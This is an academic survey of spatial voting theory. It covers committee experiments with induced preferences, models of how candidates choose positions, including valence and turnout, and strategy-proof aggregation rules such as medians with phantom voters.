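Researchers rarely know what real committee members want. In a laboratory, they can set members' preferences by paying them according to the committee's decision. Each participant receives a private ideal point in a plane and earns less money the further the committee's chosen point is from it. The researchers therefore know where the core or the uncovered set lies before the discussion begins.

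*Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (Fiorina and Plott, 1978) established this design with five-member committees. A committee started from an unattractive point at the edge of the plane. Members proposed amendments when the experimenter recognised them, and each amendment that won a majority became the current policy. The meeting ended when a majority voted to adjourn. In most sessions members could talk and say which points they preferred, but they could not reveal how much money was at stake for them. In one condition they could not discuss anything.

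The first series, which produced 40 decisions, had a core, and the core predicted the outcomes better than any rival theory. Committees behaved quite differently when little money was at stake. The rule for ending the meeting also mattered. In 17 of the 40 sessions, some proposal defeated at least five others without becoming the final decision. Ending a session as soon as a proposal had won five times, as an earlier study did, would have given a different result in those cases.

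For the third series, Fiorina and Plott moved one ideal point slightly, which emptied the core. The choices of the 15 committees in this series still clustered in the middle of the plane. None of the 16 theories tested explained this well, and Fiorina and Plott wondered whether a better one was "waiting to be discovered".

McKelvey, Ordeshook and Winer (1978) proposed an early candidate, the competitive solution, in *The Competitive Solution for N-Person Games Without Transferable Utility*. They designed it for bargaining in which members cannot pay each other, and tested it on spatial committees. Each possible majority competes with the others for the members they share, so its proposal must offer those members as much as they could get elsewhere. For A, B and C, the proposals are (1, 0) from A and B, (0, 1) from A and C, and (1.6, 1.8) from B and C. Each member is equally far from the two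 proposals that involve them, at a distance of 1 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C. The three proposals are the points where the yolk touches the sides of the triangle.

Early experiments supported the competitive solution, but McKelvey and Ordeshook could not reproduce that support in *Some experimental results that fail to support the competitive solution* (1983) and became much less enthusiastic about it. They had also questioned the core in *Experiments on the Core* (1981), where they reported that the choices of committees with free discussion did not depend solely on whether a core existed.

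### Testing the uncovered set

The uncovered set was a promising explanation for the clustering, but for years nobody could compute it for more than three voters. In 1986 McKelvey had suggested a brute-force method of laying a fine grid over the plane and checking which points can beat every other point in one or two steps. By the early 2000s ordinary computers were fast enough to run it.

*A Theory Waiting to Be Discovered and Used* (Bianco, Lynch and colleagues, 2006) applied the method to nearly a dozen of the classic experiments. According to Grofman and Godfrey, about 90% of all outcomes lay in the uncovered set. In Fiorina and Plott's third series, 12 of the 15 outcomes lay in the set and another was just outside it.

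The same group then ran its own sessions and reported them in *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule* (Bianco, Lynch and colleagues, 2008). Members again earned more the closer the decision was to their ideal point. Voting began outside the Pareto set, participants took turns at random to make proposals, and a majority could adjourn after any vote. The five-member committees met by computer and could exchange unlimited anonymous messages. In the groups of 35, which used paper and pencil, the researchers restricted or banned communication.

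Bianco, Kam and colleagues (2017), in *The uncovered set and its applications*, give the results for the 103 sessions.

| Group size and arrangement of ideal points | Sessions | Outcome in Pareto set | In uncovered set | In it or within one grid unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 members, first | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 members, second | 28 | 26 | 17 | 21 |
| 35 members, first | 25 | 25 | 10 | 16 |
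| 35 members, second | 22 | 22 | 10 | 13 |

The Pareto set contains more of the outcomes than the uncovered set, but it is much larger. The uncovered set fills about 64% of the Pareto set in the first arrangement and only 18% in the second. If the committees in the second arrangement had chosen points evenly across the Pareto set, about five of the 28 outcomes would have landed in the uncovered set, but 17 did. The uncovered set predicted the larger groups' decisions less well, since fewer than half fell strictly inside it.

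The two arrangements for 35 members differed only in that a few ideal points switched from one "party" cluster to the other. This switch moved the uncovered set towards the new majority, and the outcomes moved with it. Majorities continued to replace one policy with another within the uncovered set, so the decisions were confined to that region but were not stable.

A rival prediction uses the strong point, the policy with the smallest win set. Guillermo Owen and Lloyd Shapley showed that, with Euclidean preferences in a plane, it is a weighted average of the ideal points. Each voter's weight is the share of directions in which the median line passes through that voter's ideal point. For a triangle these shares are proportional to the angles at the corners, which gives A 50%, B 20.5% and C 29.5%. The strong point is therefore about (0.82, 0.89), close to the yolk's centre at (1, 1). Win sets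 grow with distance from the strong point, so a committee near it will find few proposals that can defeat its current policy and may stop looking.

Joseph Godfrey, Scott Feld and Bernard Grofman found that small win sets also account for about 90% of the outcomes in the classic experiments. To separate this explanation from the uncovered set, Bower-Bir, Bianco and colleagues (*Predicting majority rule*, 2015) divided the plane around each strong point into four equal slices. If only distance from the strong point mattered, each slice should contain about a quarter of the outcomes. Instead, slices that contained more of the uncovered set contained more outcomes, and this pattern was significant at the 1% level.

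That result favours the uncovered set, but Grofman and Godfrey point out that neither theory describes how people who can choose any point in a plane arrive at the predicted ones. Members cannot work backwards through an agenda, as strategic voters would, when they do not yet know which proposals will follow.

### Fairness as a rival explanation

Committee members may choose central policies because these seem fair, rather than for strategic reasons. A central point usually gives everyone a moderate payment, so this explanation and the uncovered set lead to the same prediction in most of the experiments.

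Sauermann (2021), in *Prosociality in Majority Decisions*, designed an experiment to separate the effect of equal payoffs from that of the uncovered set. Five-member committees chose points in a plane, and as usual each member's payment fell with distance from their ideal point. The treatments varied which points divided the money equally but kept the uncovered set the same. When the equal divisions lay in the uncovered set, 94% of decisions did too, compared with only 4% when the equal divisions lay outside it.

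Such a design is possible because the uncovered set depends on how members rank policies, not on how much they earn. Suppose A, B and C each receive 10 dollars minus one dollar per unit of distance from their ideal points. All three then earn 7.50 dollars at (2, 1.5). Paying B three dollars more at every point changes neither B's ranking nor the uncovered set. But it moves the point of equal pay to about (−0.27, 1.5), which is outside the triangle, so all three would earn more at some other point.

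The fall from 94% to 4% is a serious problem for the claim that strategic voting explains where small committees settle. It also casts doubt on the classic experiments, in which the theories' predictions overlapped. Fiorina and Plott had already noticed that members far from the centre sometimes pleaded for a move toward them. Participants often wrongly assumed that everyone's payments followed the same scale, and some concessions gave the outlying members more money than the central ones received.

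Fairness does not explain everything either. In Bianco and colleagues' sessions, decisions shifted towards the new majority when a few of the 35 members switched clusters, although the fairest point for the whole group can hardly have moved. The participants could say little or nothing to each other, so they had less opportunity to argue for a fair division.

Committees also tend to drift away from the core when they make repeated decisions. Sauermann (2016) found this in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, which used two of the arrangements from Fiorina and Plott's study but had the same committees make several decisions over time. Committees without a core behaved much like those with one. A majority may have no reason to leave the core in a single vote, but members who meet repeatedly may be willing to share the gains more widely.

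### What paid volunteers can show

Induced payoffs let researchers change one thing at a time. Palfrey (2014), in *Experiments in Political Economy*, argues that laboratory work can therefore support stronger claims about cause and effect than comparisons between real political systems. When Fiorina and Plott moved one ideal point and held everything else constant, they could attribute any change in the outcomes to that move. Palfrey adds that experiments force researchers to define "majority rule" exactly, by specifying who makes proposals, who recognises speakers, and how a meeting ends. The results have often depended on these details, which the general theorems leave out.

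Laboratory committee experiments cannot show that Euclidean preferences are realistic, because the experimenters impose them. From a committee that settles near the centre of a plane, we can learn how people bargain when distance determines their pay, but not whether members of a real budget committee see roads and parks as two independent dimensions, or dislike a cut as much as an equal increase. Real members also answer to parties and voters, and they may care about a policy for its own sake.

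Paying participants also does not remove the motives they bring with them. In *Transcript of a Five-Member Committee Experiment* (1976), Plott published the conversation of one such committee and described its members, all second-year law students, as skilled strategists who were also sensitive to moral concerns. If participants care about each other's earnings, their real indifference curves are no longer the circles that the experimenter drew, and the core and uncovered set computed from those circles may be wrong.

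Critics of the early experiments objected that laboratory committees were artificial. Fiorina and Plott thought the only convincing answer was to point, as a physicist would, to experimental findings that had proved useful outside the laboratory. In 1978 they conceded that experimental social science did not yet have such findings.

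## Candidates who choose positions to win votes

Committee members both make proposals and vote on them, but in an election the proposals come from candidates, who may care more about winning than about policy. The standard model is a game between two candidates, Left and Right, who announce positions simultaneously. The winner must carry out the announced policy. Every voter supports the nearer candidate and tosses a coin if the two are equally near. Each candidate prefers a win to a tie and a tie to a loss. A pair of positions is a Nash equilibrium if neither candidate could do better by changing position alone.

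### Two candidates on a line

Suppose the only issue is road spending, and the voters' ideal points are 0, 1, 4, 6 and 12 million dollars. If Left proposes 3 and Right proposes 7, the midpoint is 5 and Left wins three votes to two. Right could tie by copying Left or win by proposing 4.

Osborne (1995), in *Spatial Models of Political Competition Under Plurality Rule*, gives a general proof of Hotelling and Downs's argument. A candidate can always tie by copying the other, so nobody loses in equilibrium. If the candidates tie anywhere except at the median, either could move to the median and win outright. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to stand at the median. The result is the same if the candidates announce their positions one after the other.

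### Two candidates and two issues

When the election concerns both roads and parks, the game has an equilibrium only if the voters' preferences have a core. Duggan (2004), in *Candidate Objectives and Electoral Equilibrium*, gives a short proof for an odd number of voters. If some policy beats Right's position, Left can win for certain, and in equilibrium must do so. But Right could then copy Left and tie, so the two positions are not an equilibrium. Both candidates must therefore stand at the core policy. Voters A, B and C, with ideal points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3), have no core, so the game has no equilibrium.

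The candidates can still choose at random, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Suppose they may propose only (0, 1), (2, 0) or (1, 2), which form a majority cycle. The election is then like rock-paper-scissors, and in equilibrium each candidate proposes each policy with probability one third. Duggan and Jackson (2005) proved that mixed equilibria also exist when candidates can choose any policy, provided that indifferent voters may split their votes in any proportion. The candidates then propose only policies in the "deep uncovered set", a central region related to the uncovered set. If a small change in preferences has destroyed a core, they almost always choose positions close to the old core.

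Riker took the lack of an equilibrium as a sign that democratic politics is unstable. Duggan sees it as a reason for candidates to be unpredictable, as players are in many other games. Parties do not choose their manifestos at random, but a rival may still be unable to predict them.

### Three or more candidates

With several candidates, each wins the voters in the region closest to their position. On a line, these regions are intervals that meet at the midpoints between neighbouring candidates. In a plane, they are polygons whose sides lie on the perpendicular bisectors between neighbouring candidates, a pattern called a Voronoi diagram.

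Convergence fails even on a line if candidates can stay out and would rather do so than lose, as Osborne assumes. In equilibrium, everyone who enters must then tie. This rules out an equilibrium with three entrants, who would each have a third of the votes. A candidate alone at the left end could move inwards, take votes from the nearest rival and win, so at least two must share the leftmost position. The same is true of the rightmost position, so all three must stand at one point. But then any of them could move slightly to the side with more voters and win about half of the votes or more, while the other two split the rest.

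Four candidates can sometimes reach an equilibrium in two pairs, with each pair sharing a position. If voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1, pairs at 0.25 and 0.75 give each candidate a quarter of the votes, and no candidate gains by moving. For other electorates, one pair must stand where a quarter of the voters are to its left and the other where a quarter are to its right, and the median must lie exactly halfway between them. A slightly lopsided electorate therefore has no such equilibrium. Osborne shows that the same problem arises for almost every distribution of voters whenever there are more than two candidates.

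The threat of a third candidate can also keep two established parties apart. In Thomas Palfrey's 1984 model, two parties choose positions before a newcomer does, and all three want as many votes as possible. When voters are spread evenly, the parties choose 0.25 and 0.75 and the newcomer chooses 0.5. If the left party moved in to 0.3, the newcomer would enter just to its left and cut that party's share from 37.5% to about 22.5%. Osborne objects that maximising votes makes little sense when only the winner gains office. If candidates care only about winning and can choose not to run, one established party and the newcomer may both stand at the median while the other party does not run.

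At the other extreme, candidates may far outnumber the voters' distinct ideal points. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) proves that the candidates then occupy every ideal point, and that their distribution comes to resemble the voters' distribution.

### Votes that candidates cannot predict

The game in several dimensions lacks an equilibrium partly because a tiny move can switch a voter from one candidate to the other. Probabilistic voting models smooth out these jumps. In these models, candidates know the voters' ideal points xᵢ but not their other reasons for liking a candidate, so they can only estimate each voter's chance of supporting them. If Left stands at a and Right at b, voter i supports Left with probability F(uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(b)), where F is a smooth, increasing function and uᵢ is the voter's utility. With quadratic loss, uᵢ(a) = −β|a − xᵢ|², where β measures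 how much policy matters.

Left maximises the sum of these probabilities. Writing f for the slope of F and setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

Σ f(uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(b)) · 2β(xᵢ − a) = 0.

Left's best position is therefore a weighted average of the ideal points that gives the most weight to voters whose probabilities respond most to a change in policy. If both candidates take the same position, every utility difference is zero, all the weights are equal, and a is the mean of the ideal points. Duggan reports that the only possible equilibrium inside the policy space has both candidates at this mean. With linear loss, the same reasoning leads to the geometric median instead.

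The condition shows only that small moves bring no first-order gain. Duggan's sufficient condition for a true equilibrium is that each voter's probability of supporting a candidate is concave in that candidate's position. This holds, for example, when F is linear over all possible utility differences. Concavity fails when voting is nearly deterministic.

The five voters with ideal points 0, 1, 4, 6 and 12 have a mean ideal point of 4.6. Suppose F is the logistic curve, F(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and Right stands at the mean. If β is 0.1, Left expects 2.50 votes at the mean and 2.47 at the median, 4. If β is 1, Left still expects 2.50 votes at the mean but 2.68 at the median, so the mean is not an equilibrium. No other point can be an equilibrium, so the candidates have no stable pair of positions, even on a line.

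Melvin Hinich argued in 1977 that the median result was an artifact of assuming perfectly predictable voters. According to Duggan, later work showed that when voters are slightly unpredictable, the equilibrium in fixed positions disappears, but the candidates' mixed strategies stay close to the median rather than jumping to the mean.

The usual results also assume that voters' utility is concave, meaning that each further step a candidate takes from a voter's ideal point lowers the voter's utility at least as much as the last. Carroll and colleagues' estimates for Congress cast doubt on this assumption. *Negative Representation and Instability in Democratic Elections* (2018) drops it and finds that an election can then have several equilibria.

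### When one candidate is better liked

Candidates also differ in honesty, experience or charm. Models represent these differences as valence, an appeal that all voters value whatever their ideal points. A voter's utility from a candidate is the candidate's valence minus the squared distance between the candidate's position and the voter's ideal point.

Suppose the stronger candidate stands at a, the weaker one at b > a, and the valence advantage is v. A voter at p prefers the stronger candidate when v − (p − a)² > −(p − b)², which simplifies to

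p < (a + b)/2 + v/(2(b − a)).

The stronger candidate wins every voter on their side of the midpoint and some beyond it. In a plane, the boundary is still a straight line at right angles to the line through the candidates, but it lies closer to the weaker candidate, or even beyond that candidate.

The last term grows as the candidates approach each other, so the weaker one must keep a distance. If both propose 4 million dollars for roads, all five voters support the stronger candidate. If the stronger candidate stays at 4 and v = 4, a weaker candidate at 5 wins only voters above 6.5, while one at 6 wins those above 6. Moving beyond 6 raises the boundary again, because the midpoint then rises faster than the last term shrinks. The best gap for the weaker candidate is the square root of v. But the stronger candidate gains votes by closing the gap, so if both want as many votes as possible,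 no pair of positions is stable. A stronger candidate who only wants to win can stand at the median and be sure of a majority.

With quadratic loss, vagueness has the same effect as low valence. Osborne's example of a candidate whose position is less clear therefore has the same solution, with the difference in variance replacing v.

With probabilistic voting, a small difference in valence need not push anyone away from the mean. Schofield (2007), in *The Mean Voter Theorem*, set out conditions for convergence, and Schofield, Claassen and colleagues (2010), in *Application of a Theorem in Stochastic Models of Elections*, applied them to real elections. Suppose every candidate stands at the mean, and let ρ be the probability that a voter chooses the least-liked one. Under the logistic model, the curvature of that candidate's vote share is a positive multiple of the matrix

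2β(1 − 2ρ)V − I,

where V contains the variances and covariances of the ideal points and I is the identity matrix. The second term is the cost of moving away from the average voter. The first is a gain that exists only when ρ is below one half, because an unpopular candidate who moves gains more among the voters they approach than they lose among the others, who were unlikely supporters anyway.

The mean is a local equilibrium, meaning that no small move pays, if the curvature is negative in every direction. Adding up the diagonal of the matrix gives Schofield's convergence coefficient,

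c = 2β(1 − 2ρ)σ²,

where σ² is the sum of the variances over all dimensions. Convergence on the mean requires c to be no greater than d, the number of dimensions, and c below 1 is enough to guarantee a local equilibrium. Two equally liked candidates have ρ = 1/2 and c = 0, so small moves never pay, although a larger jump may, as in the example with β = 1.

For the 2008 American presidential election, Schofield and colleagues used one economic and one social dimension. They estimated β at 0.85, the total variance at 1.63 and John McCain's valence at 0.84 below Barack Obama's. These estimates give a ρ of 0.30 and a c of 1.1. This value of c is inconclusive because it lies between the two thresholds, but the full matrix shows that the mean was an equilibrium. If McCain's deficit had been 1.9, c would have exceeded 2 and the model would have predicted a move away from the mean.

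Yet the survey placed Obama at (−0.22, 0.75) and McCain at (0.59, −0.37), far from the mean. Schofield and colleagues attribute the gap to activists, who supply money and time and hold more extreme views than ordinary voters. Democrats who had donated money averaged 1.14 on the social scale, compared with 0.36 for other Democrats. But Schofield and colleagues calculate the activists' pull as the difference between the predicted and observed positions, so their estimate would also include the effects of anything else the model omits.

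### Azrieli's axioms

The formula "valence minus squared distance" looks like a convenience. Azrieli (2010), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Multidimensional Spatial Models of Elections*, shows what it implies about rankings that one could observe. The policy space has at least two dimensions, with a voter at every point. Four conditions together are equivalent to the existence of positions and valences that produce all the voters' rankings:

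- Each voter can compare any two candidates, and the comparisons are transitive.
- If a voter strictly prefers one candidate to another, so do all voters with close enough ideal points.
- If two voters prefer one candidate to another, so does anyone whose ideal point lies between theirs.
- Opinions are diverse. For any three candidates, each of the six possible strict rankings belongs to some voter, and a further technical condition excludes special coincidences when there are four or more candidates.

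The third condition, betweenness, makes the boundary between two candidates' supporters straight, which is why the distance must be squared. Suppose voters instead subtract the plain distance from valence, and one candidate stands at (0, 0) with valence 0 and another at (1, 0) with valence 1. Voters at (0, 1) and (0, −1) prefer the second candidate, but the voter halfway between them, at (0, 0), is indifferent.

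With two or three candidates, distance alone can reproduce any rankings that meet the conditions, because shifting all the positions together moves the boundaries just as valence would. So we cannot tell, even from complete rankings, whether one of three candidates is supported for charm or for policy unless we know the candidates' positions from another source. Azrieli gives rankings of four candidates that only valence can explain.

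The theorem does not hold on a line because there is usually no voter indifferent between three candidates, whose transitive preferences would link the three boundaries. The first and third conditions are also not enough for a finite sample of voters in a plane, since the boundaries that separate the voters' choices may imply cyclic preferences at a point where no sampled voter is located.

### Candidates who care about policy

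Candidates may want office in order to change policy. Donald Wittman and Randall Calvert studied candidates who care only about which policy wins, and found that this motive alone does not lead them to choose different positions. If their favourite policies lie on opposite sides of a known median, both candidates end up at the median, because a candidate who takes any other position can be beaten by an opponent slightly closer to the median.

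But if the candidates are uncertain about the median, they never choose the same position in equilibrium. If they did, either could move slightly towards their own favourite policy without losing anything, because a defeat would leave the policy unchanged and a victory would improve it for them.

Duggan considers a case in which the candidates' favourite positions are 0 and 1, their losses are quadratic, and the median is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If Left takes position a and Right takes position b, Left wins when the median is below their midpoint, which has probability (a + b)/2. Left's best response is a = b/3 and Right's is the mirror image, so the equilibrium positions are 0.25 and 0.75. If the median were instead equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the positions would be about 0.42 and 0.58. An equilibrium may not exist for other distributions, because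 a candidate can be indifferent between a safe position and a riskier one closer to their favourite.

Groseclose (2001), in *A model of candidate location when one candidate has a valence advantage*, adds valence to Wittman and Calvert's model, where it moves the two candidates in different directions. In Duggan's example, an advantage of v = 0.05 for Left moves Left toward the center, from 0.25 to about 0.27, and Right away from it, from 0.75 to about 0.78. Left, the better-liked candidate, is therefore more moderate than Right and wins with a probability of about 57%.

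With two issues, an equilibrium can exist for candidates who care about policy even if none exists for candidates who care only about winning. Suppose voters A, B and C choose between two candidates whose favourite policies are (−3, −1) and (−1, −3), and both candidates propose (0, 0). Any policy that beats (0, 0) needs the votes of B and C, so it must raise both budgets, which neither candidate wants. Duggan and Mark Fey found that such equilibria can survive small changes in preferences when there are two issues, but almost never exist when there are three or more.

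All these models assume that winners keep their promises. Alberto Alesina pointed out in 1988 that if candidates cannot commit to their promises and face only one election, voters should ignore the campaign and expect each candidate to enact his or her favourite policy if elected. The candidates' policies then do not converge.

### Voters who may stay home

A candidate who moves to the centre can also lose votes if the move leaves people with too little reason to turn out. In *Costly Voting in the Hotelling–Downs Model* (Wolf and Meir, 2026), people vote only if the difference between their distances to the two candidates exceeds their personal cost of voting.

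Suppose ideal points and voting costs are both spread evenly from 0 to 1, and let g = b − a be the gap between the candidates. For voters to the left of a, the probability of voting is g. It then falls steadily to zero at the midpoint between the candidates, so Left receives a·g + g²/4 of the possible votes. If Left moves inwards while Right stays still, a rises and g falls by the same amount, and Left's total is largest when a = g/2. With Right in the mirror-image position, the candidates stand at 0.25 and 0.75, and 37.5% of people vote.

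This result depends on what the candidates want. If each maximises the margin over the other instead of the number of votes, both choose 0.5 with the same electorate. It also depends on how voters decide. In John Ledyard's 1984 model, voters consider how likely their vote is to change the result, and with quadratic loss both candidates converge on the mean, so nobody has a reason to vote.

### Do parties converge?

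Complete convergence is rare. Wolf and Meir cite several studies that found systematic departures from the median in elections to the US House and Senate, and one that found members of Congress to be more extreme than their constituents. But candidates may have an incentive to move toward the centre and still stop short of it, so the gap between parties does not show that the incentive is absent.

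Di Tella, Kotti and colleagues (2025), in *Keep Your Enemies Closer*, looked for this pull within campaigns, using the websites of US House candidates from 2002 to 2016 and French manifestos from 1958 to 2022. Candidates moved towards the centre between the primary or first round and the final vote. To test whether candidates were responding to their rivals, the researchers compared opponents who narrowly qualified for the last round with those who narrowly missed it. Candidates moved towards those who qualified. Chance largely decides such close results, so this is good evidence that competition causes the movement, at least in what candidates write.

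According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, French candidates shift left or right to counter a particular opponent, but American candidates rarely move towards their opponent's ideology and mostly adapt the complexity of their language. The simple model does not explain why candidates adjust their ideology less in a two-party system, where its assumptions fit best, than in a multiparty one. One possible reason is that changing position can hurt a candidate. In a model by Fournier, Grillo and Tsodikovich (2025), candidates who expect to be hurt badly by changing position start further from the centre and become more moderate during close campaigns.

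Turnout also seems to affect candidates' positions. Wolf and Meir report a study of eleven Western European countries from 1977 to 2016 in which parties became more extreme as their voters polarised, most strongly where turnout was low. This fits the idea that abstention weakens the incentive to move to the centre, but it does not confirm their own model. In that model, positions depend on how strongly turnout responds to the difference between the candidates, and an electorate with lower turnout can have less polarised candidates.

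## Rules that give voters no reason to misreport their ideal points

A group can decide without candidates or agenda setters by asking its members for their ideal points and applying a fixed formula to the answers. The difficulty is getting honest answers. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

### Averages and medians

The five committee members who want 0, 1, 4, 6 and 12 million dollars of extra road spending could adopt the average of their figures, 4.6 million. But the member at 12 could raise the average to 12 by asking for 49, and the member at 0 could lower it to 0 by asking for a cut of 23 million. A single voter can move an average anywhere, as El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) recall in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*.

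Limiting the reports does not remove the incentive to misreport. Suppose the committee accepts only figures from 0 to 20. The members with ideal points 0, 1 and 4 then report 0, the member at 12 reports 20, and the member at 6 reports 10, which makes the average 6. No member can gain by changing only their own report.

If the committee adopts the median instead, the outcome is 4, and it stays at 4 when the member at 12 reports 49. A member whose ideal point is above or below the median can change the outcome only by reporting a figure on the other side of the median, which moves the outcome further from that ideal point. Groups cannot gain either. To raise the median, at least one member whose ideal point is 4 or less must report more than 4, and that member loses. The argument requires only single-peaked preferences.

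With an even number of voters, whether a median rule is strategy-proof depends on how it handles the two middle reports. If two voters have ideal points 0 and 1 and the rule takes the midpoint of their reports, the voter at 0 can report −1 and move the outcome from 1/2 to 0. A rule that always takes the lower of the two middle reports is strategy-proof.

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if voters may rank the options in any way and at least three outcomes are possible, only a dictatorship is strategy-proof. The theorem does not apply to the median rule because single-peakedness rules out most rankings.

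### Phantom voters

Other rules besides the median also give voters no reason to misreport. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considered rules in which each voter reports only a peak. He proved that a rule on a line is strategy-proof, anonymous (it ignores who made which report) and efficient (the outcome is always in the Pareto set) exactly when it takes the median of the n reports and n − 1 fixed extra votes, now known as phantom voters. Phantom voters may lie at plus or minus infinity, and a pair at opposite infinities cancels out.

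For the five-member committee, different phantoms give familiar rules.

| Phantom votes | Outcome | Equivalent rule |
|---|---|---|
| none (or two at each infinity) | 4 | simple majority |
| two at 2 | 2 | four votes needed to change a budget of 2 |
| two at 9 | 6 | four votes needed to change a budget of 9 |
| four at 2 | 2 | unanimity needed to change a budget of 2 |
| four at minus infinity | 0 | lowest figure wins |

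In general, placing 2k − n − 1 phantoms at the current policy reproduces a rule that requires k votes for a change. The policy then moves only as far as the nearer pivot. Phantoms can also reproduce the outcome of the game in which members exaggerate within limits. Phantoms at 4, 8, 12 and 16 give the committee an outcome of 6, the same as when members exaggerate and their reports between 0 and 20 are averaged, but with the phantoms no member has a reason to misreport.

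Border and Jordan (1981, final version 1983) explain where the phantoms come from in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*. They call a rule uncompromising if a voter above the outcome cannot change it by reporting any other point above it, and likewise below. On a line with Euclidean preferences, every strategy-proof rule that respects unanimity (if all the ideal points coincide, it selects that point) is uncompromising. If an outcome is nobody's ideal point, we can therefore move the reports above it as far up as we like, and those below it as far down, without changing it. If the rule is also anonymous, such an outcome can depend only on how many reports lie above it. With n voters, that number is between 1 and n − 1, so there are at most n − 1 such outcomes, and these are the phantoms.

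Border and Jordan also show that a differentiable uncompromising rule must be constant or dictatorial, so it cannot resemble an average. Their rules need not be anonymous, so some voters can count for more than others. For example, the consortium that ran Iran's oil industry from 1954 weighted its member companies by their shares. Each company named a total output for the year, and the consortium adopted the highest level that companies with at least 70% of the shares wanted to reach or exceed.

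A few more rules give voters no reason to lie when preferences are Euclidean than when they are merely single-peaked. Suppose a committee must either raise a budget by one million or cut it by one million, and it raises the budget if any member's ideal change is above zero. With Euclidean preferences nobody can gain by lying, because only members whose ideal is above zero prefer the increase. With single-peaked preferences, a member whose ideal is zero may also prefer the increase, and can get it by reporting 0.1. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *On strategy-proofness and symmetric single-peakedness*, characterise these additional rules, in which the outcome can jump as reports change. By Border and Jordan's result, none of them respects unanimity.

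Some decisions also involve people who have a worst point instead of a best one, as neighbours of a planned waste site might. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) shows that every strategy-proof rule for such mixed groups works in two steps. The reported best points first narrow the choice to at most two options, and the reported worst points then complete the decision.

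### One median for each issue

With two issues, a committee can take the median of the reported road figures and the median of the reported parks figures. For A (0, 0), B (4, 0) and C (0, 3), this coordinate-wise median is (0, 0), the same outcome as separate votes on the two budgets. The rule is strategy-proof under Euclidean preferences. A voter's squared distance from the outcome is the squared difference on roads plus the squared difference on parks. A false road figure can only leave the road median unchanged or move it further from the voter, and it does not affect the parks median.

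Two voters can still gain by misreporting together. If B and C both report (1.44, 1.92), which they both prefer to (0, 0), it becomes the outcome. Bordes, Laffond and Le Breton (2012) prove in *Euclidean Preferences, Option Sets and Strategy Proofness* that in two or more dimensions, the only rules that can select any policy and never let a coalition misreport to the benefit of all its members are dictatorships.

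As with separate votes, the outcome depends on the axes. A circle looks the same from every direction, so with Euclidean preferences the medians are strategy-proof along any two perpendicular axes. Let the first axis make an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees with the roads axis. The positions of A, B and C along it are 0, 4 cos θ and 3 sin θ, so the median is the smaller of the last two. Along the other axis their positions are 0, −4 sin θ and 3 cos θ, and the median is always 0. The outcome therefore lies in direction θ from A, at a distance of

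min(4 cos θ, 3 sin θ).

As the axes turn, the outcome moves along an arc from (0, 0) to (1.44, 1.92), which it reaches at about 53 degrees, and then returns along another arc. The social cost ranges from about 6.89, at roughly 25 degrees, to 7.4. But the committee must fix the axes before it sees the reports, because otherwise members could lie to influence the choice.

### Why medians are hard to avoid

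Border and Jordan allow voters to weigh the issues differently. A voter's utility is −Σ aⱼ(xⱼ − pⱼ)², where p is the ideal point and the weights aⱼ are positive. They prove that, in any number of dimensions, a rule that respects unanimity is strategy-proof exactly when it decides each issue by a separate strategy-proof rule that also respects unanimity. One voter could dictate the road budget and another the parks budget. The rule must separate the issues themselves, because voters with unequal weights could manipulate medians taken along tilted axes. If preferences may also link the issues, even slightly, so that the road budget a voter wants depends on the parks budget, the only strategy-proof rules that respect unanimity are dictatorships.

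If all voters have Euclidean preferences in a plane, the axes of a coordinate-wise median can point in any direction. Three papers show, under different conditions, that coordinate-wise medians for some pair of perpendicular axes are the only anonymous and strategy-proof rules. Kim and Roush's *Nonmanipulability in two dimensions* (1984) assumes continuity, meaning that small changes in the reports never make the outcome jump. *Pareto Optimality, Anonymity, and Strategy-Proofness in Location Problems* (1992), by Peters, van der Stel and Storcken, adds efficiency, and their *Range convexity, continuity, and strategy-proofness of voting schemes* (1993) replaces efficiency with unanimity.

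| Condition added to anonymity and strategy-proofness | Phantom voters | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| continuity | n + 1 | Kim and Roush |
| respect for unanimity | n − 1 | *Range convexity, continuity, and strategy-proofness of voting schemes* |
| outcome always in the Pareto set | none, and n must be odd | Peters and colleagues |

An even number of voters thus doesn't prevent strategy-proofness, but it can prevent efficiency. With an odd number, the coordinate-wise median is always in the Pareto set. If it weren't, everyone would gain from a small move in some direction, say towards more spending on both roads and parks, so nobody could want the median amount or less of both. But a majority wants at most the median amount for roads and a majority wants at most the median amount for parks. Two majorities always share a member, so somebody does want the median amount or less of both.

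An even-sized committee can split into two halves with no member in common. If B and C are the only members and the phantom is at (0, 0), the outcome is (0, 0), though both prefer (1.44, 1.92). Wherever else the phantom is placed, the same problem arises for some other pair of ideal points. Bordes and colleagues report Peters and colleagues' general result that with an even number of voters, no anonymous, strategy-proof rule always stays in the Pareto set. Giving a chair two votes would solve the problem in the plane, but the rule would no longer be anonymous.

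In three or more dimensions, no such rule exists even when the number of voters is odd, because three majorities need not have a member in common. If three voters have ideal points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0). All three voters would prefer (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is closer to each of their ideal points.

### Manipulating the geometric median

The geometric median has the lowest social cost, is anonymous and is always in the Pareto set. But it is not a coordinate-wise median, so by Peters and colleagues' theorem it is not strategy-proof, as Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020) conclude in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*.

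The geometric median of A, B and C is (0.70, 0.75), which is 3.39 from B. If B falsely reports (4, 0.51), the outcome moves to (0.79, 0.99), which is only 3.36 from B's real ideal point. All voters pull on the outcome with equal force, so B cannot pull harder by exaggerating but can change the direction of the pull. The pulls balance only where the lines from the outcome to A and C meet at 120 degrees, so the outcome must lie on an arc between A and C. B's honest report does not produce the point on that arc nearest to B's ideal point.

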